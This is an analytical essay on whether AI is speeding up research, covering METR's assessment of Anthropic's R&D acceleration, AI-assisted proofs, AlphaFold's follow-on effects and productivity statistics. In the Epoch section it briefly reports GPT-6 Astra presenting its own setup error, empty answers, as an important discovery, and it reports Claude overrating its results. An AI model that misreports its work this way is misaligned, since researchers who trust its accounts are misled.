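Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training and designing models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reports. This compute figure supports METR's conclusion only indirectly, because a model can stay below that level and still use several times as much compute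 as its predecessor. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the Mythos and Fable models, which are behind the steepest part of the curve, may have used more than $10^{26}$ operations.

Kaplan's charts also show pretraining loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text after the first stage of training. Loss falls as models get better, and tuning a model to benchmarks should not lower it, because it is not calculated from benchmark scores. But it does not include anything models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when they practise writing code and solving science problems. Much recent progress may have come from that stage.

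Better algorithms could have come from people, AI or both. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the true acceleration is 1.4x and AI's share is the same, AI makes progress only 1.3 times as fast.

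The best rival explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same training method as OpenAI, a year later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's public index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason through problems step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have sped up much research. OpenAI's models drove that acceleration, and Anthropic's showed no sign of it until their own trend roughly doubled in late 2025.

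This would also explain why the acceleration shrinks when METR includes other developers, since some of them had sped up before. METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. It believes AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers cannot see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said publishing this information could help other developers speed up, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Full publication might still have left the findings open to dispute, because METR says much of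 the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private accounts had already differed. In August the company publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

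Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities work. A change in that split could have sped up progress without any help from AI, so the check might have helped narrow down the causes.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

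Progress comes from both compute and algorithms, so if compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3 times, which is right if algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of progress. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and can replace each other fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Then doubling the researchers' work multiplies the discoveries by only $\sqrt{2}$, so the speedup of researchers has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra starts from a two- to threefold speedup in algorithms and gets a four- to ninefold speedup of researchers. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate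 to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and the developers in its first trial had badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. Anthropic's code output is firmer evidence, but it doesn't measure research. Contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a personal analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, infers from the increase that coding agents alone at least double a researcher's output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

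The tenfold figure depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, which roughly fits Anthropic's scenarios for other sciences, limited compute for experiments would mean that even infinitely fast researchers could only double the rate of algorithmic progress, raising the total rate of progress by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. That would fit the lower estimates of the acceleration but not METR's central one. If AI did double that total rate, then thinking replaces experiments more easily in AI research than the scenarios assume for science in general.

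### Skills that benchmarks miss

Two weeks after the assessment, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models and warned that the skills AI research needs are becoming harder to measure. One reason, according to item response theory, is that a model whose ability far exceeds a benchmark's difficulty scores nearly 100 percent, and so does a model twice as good. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way, which could just as easily hide an acceleration as exaggerate it.

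METR therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly on tasks a computer can check, but did worse when they had to use judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

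Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave AI models its own staff's work, including coding, graphic design and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but a person would still have had to reject or revise their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. A researcher who missed the mistake could have spent weeks pursuing a false result.

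Epoch later tested newer models, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none met Epoch's employee standard. The standard is strict, but models can go from missing it to meeting it quickly. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

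These results don't contradict METR's estimate, which concerns the rate of improvement. Models can improve twice as fast and still be unable to do a whole job. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration METR measured came mainly from AI helping people, so a field's progress may speed up considerably before AI can replace its researchers.

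Data from inside OpenAI and Google weaken the assumption that points on an index translate into finished work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with extrapolated benchmark results for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's real-world figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the same holds at Anthropic, doubling the rate on the index could mean a smaller gain in useful research.

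### Why other sciences may not follow

AI research is unusually easy for AI to accelerate. Its experiments run on computers, so an agent can write the code, start a run and read the result without anyone preparing a sample. Cell biologists can write a protocol in an afternoon but still have to wait weeks for the cells. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more.

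Results in AI research are also easy to score, and a model's loss helps researchers forecast how strong it will be. With clear scores, researchers can discard bad ideas early, and companies can use reinforcement learning to train AI on the same kind of work. Historians and ecologists rarely get such clear answers, and sometimes wait years for any answer.

Who does the research also matters. Anthropic's staff use models that nobody outside the company has, know how those models work, and can build tools for their own needs. Few university departments could afford to run as many AI agents as Anthropic's staff do, or would know how to use them.

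Even with these advantages, Anthropic's measured rate of progress only about doubled, despite having employees who felt 12 times as fast. If other sciences lose as much of the individual speedup, scientists would have to feel much faster before their field progressed noticeably faster. Compressed progress would require ten times the old rate for a decade, whereas Anthropic has had about twice the old rate for a year.

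Part of the comparison counts against the sceptics, however. AI research also has a physical bottleneck, because researchers compete for a limited supply of chips. Anthropic appears to have sped up anyway, partly by trying more ideas and perhaps by choosing better experiments. A laboratory might also speed up by using AI to get more from each run of an expensive instrument. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

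### Better AI as an input to every field

Other sciences could also benefit, even if they don't resemble AI research. Their scientists use the models that AI companies build, so faster progress on those models brings forward whatever AI can eventually do for biology or physics. If a model able to design a good drug trial would have taken ten years to develop at the old pace, it would take just over five years at 1.9 times that pace and about seven at 1.4 times. METR's fixed-task pilot found that people finished a computational task 1.8 times as fast with a newer model.

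The effect could compound, because better models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if companies do not train much larger models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, and a single year of data is not enough to show that it will.

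If AI's abilities keep improving, a constant speedup could also become an acceleration, because AI would keep taking over more research tasks. Chemistry could accelerate this way without chemists discovering anything about AI, as long as AI companies keep releasing models that can do more of a chemist's work. But scientists outside the companies cannot use models that are kept internal, and as of early December Anthropic had kept its three newest models internal.

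A laboratory gains more when AI takes on new parts of a project than when it gets faster at the parts it already handles. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, many of which AI already does quickly. Laboratories would gain most from AI that could choose the right experiment or notice when a surprising result is only a mistake in the setup, but METR and Epoch found models weakest at these kinds of judgement.

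## What individual AI discoveries show about the pace of science

Most sciences have no index like the one METR used to estimate Anthropic's rate of progress. People who think AI is already speeding up those sciences usually point to particular discoveries, and there were some remarkable ones in the autumn of 2026. A single discovery is good evidence that AI can do a certain kind of work, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's results in mathematics an "existence proof" in this sense. But the pace of discovery also depends on how many attempts failed, how soon people would have found the same thing without AI, and how much work it takes to check the answer.

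### The autumn proofs

In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the answer in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of agent time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

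In October OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, again with a Lean version, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems, had been open since 2002. OpenAI released hundreds of other results the same day. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, though the hardest probably took far more.

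In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Measuring only Claude's running time would therefore leave out Alpöge's part of the work.

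### An enzyme system with no known function

The best-known biological result of the autumn is harder to assess. On 23 September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in 21 hours while searching a library of millions of DNA sequences. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) explains that the agents found a repeating pattern around an enzyme biologists already knew. Anthropic says nobody had described this pattern before, and compares it to the one that led to CRISPR.

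As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. A biologist objected in a widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. CRISPR's path to a gene editor took 25 years, which supports the objection, and Anthropic's agents are roughly at the start of such a path. Amodei thinks a shortage of talent causes these delays. A better test of that view would be how quickly AI helps biologists find out what the new system does and whether it is useful.

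The pattern may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre does not allege deliberate copying, but thinks people probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If Mestre is right about the overlap, biologists would have learned of the pattern fairly soon even without the agents. The agents may still have done in a day what took the Copenhagen team much longer.

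### Choosing problems that suit the model

Researchers can also get more striking results by picking the right problems. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist and visiting researcher at Anthropic, looked for what he calls "Claude-shaped problems", which reward broad knowledge, fluent coding and the ability to combine methods from different fields, but don't need deep new concepts. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) reports that he accumulated 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months, all still needing further work and verification in October.

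One project tested an ecological theory in which chance alone changes the mix of tree species in a forest. Ecologists had had an equation for testing the theory since 2005, but it took too much computation to use at scale. Schwartz and Claude did the computation and found that species in a Panamanian forest change 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows. James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, admired the calculation but told Schwartz that many ecologists would be unimpressed, because they already knew that chance was too slow to explain the changes. He suggested subtracting the theory's prediction from the data and studying what was left, which gave the project a more interesting question.

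Schwartz found that in almost every project outside physics, Claude's result was technically correct but became interesting only after an expert had redirected the work. Claude also tended to overrate its own results, which Schwartz could see in physics but not in fields he knew less well.

The 36 manuscripts are weak evidence of how much AI would speed up an average project, because Schwartz chose problems that suited Claude's strengths. The results are no less real for that, and if science contains thousands of neglected problems that suit AI, researchers could speed up discovery by working on more of them. How much this would add depends on how valuable the answers are, and the ecology project suggests that some are less valuable than they first appear.

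### Failed attempts

In August, before any of the autumn proofs, OpenAI published ten results, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) calls "a selection of ten". Willison (2026) noted that the company gave the cost of each result, less than \$2,000, but not the number of problems on which it had spent as much and failed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", meaning that they report successes but not the number of attempts.

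A discovery can cost far more when failed attempts are counted. Epoch AI ran GPT-6 Astra many times on 68 unsolved problems, and it solved five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the successful attempts cost between \$47 and \$1,384 each. Epoch AI spent over \$220,000 on all the attempts, including the failures, or about \$44,000 per problem solved.

In its October release, OpenAI disclosed how many open problems its model had tried. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000, or 9 percent, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6 percent of the problems tried. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at \$100 to \$1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones,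 including them raises the cost to about \$1,100 to \$11,000 per result, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary. Because each attempt costs so little, a model with a low success rate could still have a large effect on a field.

### Lists of problems with a fixed denominator

A list of questions fixed in advance avoids much of the reporting problem, because everyone can see which ones remain unsolved. Thomas Bloom's website catalogues the many hundreds of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. By September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. But the list has grown, from 1,179 when Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described the site. The problems also vary greatly in difficulty, and Bloom says many of those AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

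Bloom therefore picked 68 problems for FrontierMath Erdős that he considered the most difficult and interesting of those still open in August 2026. Each solution must be a Lean proof or disproof, and each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of \$300 and 72 hours. The table compares the results with those for other lists.

| Problems | Who or what attempted them | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
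| 353 statements of Erdős problems in Lean | One proof-search agent | 9 | 2.5% |
| Bloom's 68 Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 2 | 3% |
| Bloom's 68 Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 5 | 7% |
| Bloom's 68 Erdős problems | Anyone, with or without AI, by 29 October | 17 | 25% |
| About 4,000 open problems | OpenAI's internal model | 372, some only in part | 9% |
| 10 problems that mathematicians had solved but not published | Four AI systems | 7 | 70% |

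The last row comes from the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on fresh research problems with short proofs. AI scored higher there than in the other rows, which suggests that problems nobody has yet solved are much harder.

The progress on Bloom's 68 Erdős problems is the clearest sign outside AI research that AI has sped up a whole area of science. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that none had been solved in August and 17 had been solved by 29 October. Erdős died in 1996, so the problems were at least about 30 years old. If people had been solving such problems at 2 percent a year, they would have solved one of the 68 about every nine months. Solving 17 in under three months is a very large increase, and selective reporting can't explain it, because Bloom chose the problems beforehand.

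It is less clear whether this speed will last. OpenAI's October release accounts for many of the 17, so the series is largely one big step so far. A powerful new tool will quickly solve the problems within its reach, even if the next batch takes years. That would be a level gain, whereas an acceleration would require each new generation of models to solve problems that earlier ones could not. Epoch AI can test this by running later models on the remaining problems with the same budget, although solutions to the solved ones will gradually enter the models' training data.

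Epoch AI's other list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, is harder to use for tracking progress over time. A computer program checks each proposed solution, which limits the list to questions whose answer is something like a number, a graph or an algorithm. The list has changed repeatedly since its launch, and reached 50 problems in July 2026. Epoch AI removed the first problem that AI solved, after deciding that it was not notable enough, and has also removed problems that its programs could not check reliably. In September it added a "human + AI" label for joint solutions. There are good reasons for these changes, but they alter both the number of solutions and the number of problems. The solved share is also unlikely to reach 100 percent, since Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

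### When people would have got there anyway

A discovery speeds up science only by the time between its actual date and the date on which people would otherwise have made it. Nobody can observe that second date. For famous problems, age gives a rough guide. If a problem has been open for $T$ years, and nothing else is known about how close a solution is, a common rule of thumb puts the chance that it would stay open for another $t$ years at

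$$P = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

By this rule, the chance of staying open for at least another ten years without AI was 94 percent for the Riemann hypothesis, 90 percent for Navier–Stokes, and 71 percent for the Unique Games Conjecture. The rule doesn't account for mathematicians' progress, so these figures are probably too high for any problem they were close to solving. Still, AI very likely brought at least some of the three proofs forward by decades.

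Proving the Riemann hypothesis did not necessarily move mathematics itself forward by decades. Mathematicians had long been proving theorems that assume the hypothesis, so they already had part of the benefit of a proof. OpenAI's October release included a partial result towards the hypothesis that went far beyond anything mathematicians had known, and Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis less than seven weeks later. Counting these as two separate advances would exaggerate the pace of discovery, because the full proof superseded the partial result.

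The answer also depends on whether one imagines removing a single AI system or all AI. Ten weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger one, also with a lot of help from AI. Without OpenAI's system, mathematicians would have waited only ten more weeks for a proof, but without any AI they might have waited decades. The enzyme finding looks different because the Copenhagen team had apparently already found the pattern.

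### What it costs to check an answer

Mathematics is an unusually good field for AI because a computer can check a Lean proof. Nobody has to trust the AI, and a lab can run thousands of attempts and discard the failures with little effort. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question, as Bloom did for the statements that Epoch AI used AI to translate into Lean.

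Writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. OpenAI's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, announced in May 2026, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Without a Lean proof, experts have to check the prose, and First Proof needed thirty referees for 39 submissions. Of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues regard corrections like these as normal for research at this level.

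A correct proof may also be hard to learn from. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet reuse whatever ideas made the proof work. New methods often matter more to later research than the theorem they prove, so the proof may contribute more once people or AI systems have distilled it.

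Biologists usually need experiments to check their ideas, so AI could find odd patterns in DNA thousands of times faster without biologists learning any sooner what those patterns do. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about fields where researchers check results in the laboratory.

### AlphaFold after five years

AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in late 2020, is one of the few AI breakthroughs old enough to have measurable follow-on effects. Laboratories used to spend months or years, and often \$100,000 or more, determining the structure of a single protein. In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for free, and a year later it had more than 200 million. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, count about 61,600 experimental structures from 2017 to early 2024, after removing duplicates, or roughly 8,500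 a year. The first release alone contained about as many structures as laboratories would have produced in 43 years. The predictions vary in reliability, but by a simple count they amount to far more than a century of progress in a decade.

Although Hill and Stein expected that laboratories might do fewer experiments, laboratories kept depositing structures in the field's public archive at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's predictions became freely available, and kept publishing them in good journals. Biologists used AlphaFold mainly as a starting point for interpreting their own measurements. Continuing these experiments may not be the best use of their time, since senior scientists may simply prefer the work they trained for.

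The effect was larger in research that uses protein structures. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did, for which the predictions added little. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second. One laboratory, for example, was studying how zebrafish sperm recognise eggs. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein suggested which sperm proteins might work together, and the team confirmed this with experiments.

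This increase does not show that biologists did more research in total. Suppose each group of proteins had 100 papers a year. A 20 percent relative rise could mean 120 papers on the first group and 100 on the second, or 109 and 91, which leaves the total unchanged. Hill and Stein describe the result as a shift towards less-studied proteins, which could be valuable even if the number of papers did not change.

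Researchers found no increase in early-stage drug research on the newly predicted proteins over three years. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many of their experiments private, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Any effect on drug approvals would take longer to appear.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, estimate that experimental structures rose by 41 percent for proteins that AlphaFold predicts well throughout, and by 64 percent for follow-up work on proteins that laboratories had already studied. Much of the extra work investigated how proteins change shape or bind to other molecules, which AlphaFold2 did not settle. The number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time did not increase, and these proteins were more often close relatives of ones that laboratories already understood.

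The 41 percent is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total because Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, and laboratories may have moved some experiments from one group to the other. Whether AlphaFold broadened or narrowed biology also depends on the measure. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* finds fewer structures from new protein families, while Hill and Stein find more research on neglected proteins. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) also concludes that the predictions expanded the field. Biologists could be studying the functions of more proteins while determining fewer structures from new families.

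Mohnen and Gans worry about the effect on later AI models, which will learn from the protein structures that laboratories determine today. If laboratories rarely explore unfamiliar proteins, future models will have less data where their predictions are weakest. A tool could then speed up research now but make further gains harder, so the acceleration might not last.

The research organisation Innovation Growth Lab looked at AlphaFold2's effect further downstream, on patents, clinical articles and disease research. Its *AI and science are colliding* describes that effect as moderate and mixed, and often similar to that of other advances in structural biology. It suggests that five years may be too short to see applications, and that AlphaFold2 covers only a narrow part of the work needed to develop a drug. More time would help applications appear, but the other steps in drug development will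 remain a constraint until AI or something else speeds them up.

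## What the aggregate indicators of science and productivity show

Aggregate indicators cover a whole field or economy, so they combine thousands of contributions like AlphaFold's with everything people achieve without AI. They can't isolate AI's share, but compressed progress would be large enough to change them. The clearest change since 2023 is in American output per hour, and economists disagree about whether AI caused it.

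### Progress per researcher

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, whose 2020 study supplied the 18-fold figure for computer chips, define research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the technology}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

The numerator is something countable, such as transistors per chip or crop yield. The denominator is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which converts salaries, equipment and materials into a single number of researcher-equivalents.

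Computer chips are a well-known example of falling research productivity. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily at roughly 35 percent a year, doubling about every two years in line with Moore's law, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity, measured as growth per unit of effort, therefore fell 18-fold, halving roughly every ten years. An AI tool that doubled what each chip researcher achieves would offset about one decade of that decline.

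Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole had fallen about 41-fold since the 1930s, or 5 percent a year. For new drugs, it fell elevenfold between 1970 and 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving a net fivefold decline by 2014.

These declines depend on measuring progress in percentages. Twenty-one doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about two million, so in absolute terms each researcher in 2014 was adding far more transistors than a researcher in 1971. Percentages suit economic growth because incomes also grow in percentages. They are a less obvious choice for biology, where nobody expects the number of important discoveries to double at regular intervals.

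Official figures allow a rough update of research productivity for the whole economy. American total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). If research effort grew by 4 percent a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, it was about 42 percent higher in the middle of the later period than in the middle of the earlier one. Research productivity, measured as TFP growth per unit of research effort, would then have risen by 17 percent, whereas the old trend implied a fall of more than a third.

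A different series is less encouraging, and implies that research productivity fell by about 8 percent. Huiyu Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports TFP growth of 0.7 percent a year since 2023 and 0.5 percent from 2005 to 2022, after adjusting for how hard firms work their staff and machines. The decline may have slowed, but the growth rates are so small that rounding alone could turn the fall into a rise.

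### Whether papers still change direction

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, tried to measure how often research replaces earlier work instead of extending it. Their index looks at who cites a paper in the five years after publication. In its simplest form it is

$$D = \frac{n_F - n_B}{n_F + n_B + n_R}$$

Here $n_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_B$ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $n_R$ is the number that cite only its references. The score is 1 if all of these later papers cite the paper without its references, and −1 if all of them cite both. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which made an existing theory of electrons usable and became one of the most cited in physics,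 scores −0.22.

Across 45 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell by between 92 and 100 percent from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. The average score for patents fell by between 79 and 92 percent from 1980 to 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive works hardly changed. Most of the decline came from growth in the number of papers that extend earlier work, so the figures don't show that breakthroughs became rarer in absolute terms.

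Holst and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic problem in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. If a database has no references for a paper, it can't count later citations to them, so $n_B$ and $n_R$ are both zero and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Such gaps are more common for old papers. Suppose 10 percent of papers in an early year score 1 because their references are missing, and the rest average 0.02, which makes the overall average 0.118. If the gaps later shrink to 1 percent of papers, the average drops to 0.030, a fall of 75 percent with no change in the science.

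Holst and colleagues found that removing these papers eliminates most of the decline. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they account for missing references, and that it also appears with other measures. The decline may therefore be real, but the 92 to 100 percent figure is much too unreliable to measure how far science has slowed. Reference lists have also grown longer, which pushes scores down by giving later papers more chances to cite a predecessor.

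This record cannot yet show any effect of generative AI. The published series ends with papers from 2010, and a paper from 2023 needs citations through 2028 for a five-year score. AI could also shift the index merely through citation habits, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors cite somewhat different works after adopting it.

### New drugs

The drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an average of about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024. It approved 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. Approvals had doubled before drug companies began using chatbots, and have fallen slightly since. Annual totals vary widely, from 37 to 59 since 2018, and a minor variation on an existing treatment counts the same as a first cure.

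Trial records show where drugs fail. The table gives averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), a study by the biotechnology trade association BIO and two data companies.

| Stage | Share of drugs that pass | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 52% | 2.3 years |
| Phase II, first evidence that the drug works | 29% | 3.6 years |
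| Phase III, large trials | 58% | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 1.3 years |
| All stages | 7.9% | 10.5 years |

The overall success rate was 9.6 percent in the previous edition, which covered 2006 to 2015, so the trend before generative AI was flat or slightly down.

In the small number of trials completed so far, drugs that AI helped discover have succeeded more often than usual. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, counted 21 successes in 24 completed phase I trials and 4 in 10 completed phase II trials. The phase I success rate is well above the usual 52 percent, though companies may have started with safer, better-understood targets. The phase II result is weak evidence, because at the usual 29 percent success rate, ten drugs would produce at least four successes about a third of the time.

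If both rates held up and later stages stayed the same, about 18 percent of drugs entering trials would reach patients instead of 8 percent. The higher success rate would not shorten the ten and a half years, which depend on recruiting patients and waiting to see what happens to them.

Few AI-designed drugs have got far enough in trials to test this. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, completed a phase II trial of 71 patients in which those on the highest dose gained lung capacity and those on placebo lost some. Takeda's zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, succeeded in phase III at the end of 2025. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends partly on the definition. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

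### American productivity since 2023

The economic statistics are more up to date. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, rises when workers have more equipment and software, when the workforce becomes more skilled or experienced, or when total factor productivity (TFP) rises. TFP is closer to what science and technology contribute, but it also reflects better management, measurement errors and anything else statisticians can't attribute to capital or labour.

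The table uses annual growth rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series for labour productivity and the bureau's matching series for TFP.

| Year | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 2022 | −1.6% | −1.1% |
| 2023 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Output per hour grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Some of the recent growth may be recovery from the slump of 2022, since including that year lowers the average to 1.5 percent. Growth since the end of 2019 is a safer measure, and it is still above the earlier rate. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports from the official release that output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since then, and by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter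 of 2026. Seven years of growth at 2.2 percent leaves output per hour about 5 percent above the old trend.

The 3.6 percent in that headline is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, and single quarters are nearly useless here. Growth in the first quarter of 2026 was revised from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, according to Quartz (2026), and the second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Even the strong growth of 2024 and 2025 partly reflects revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked for most of those two years and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity.

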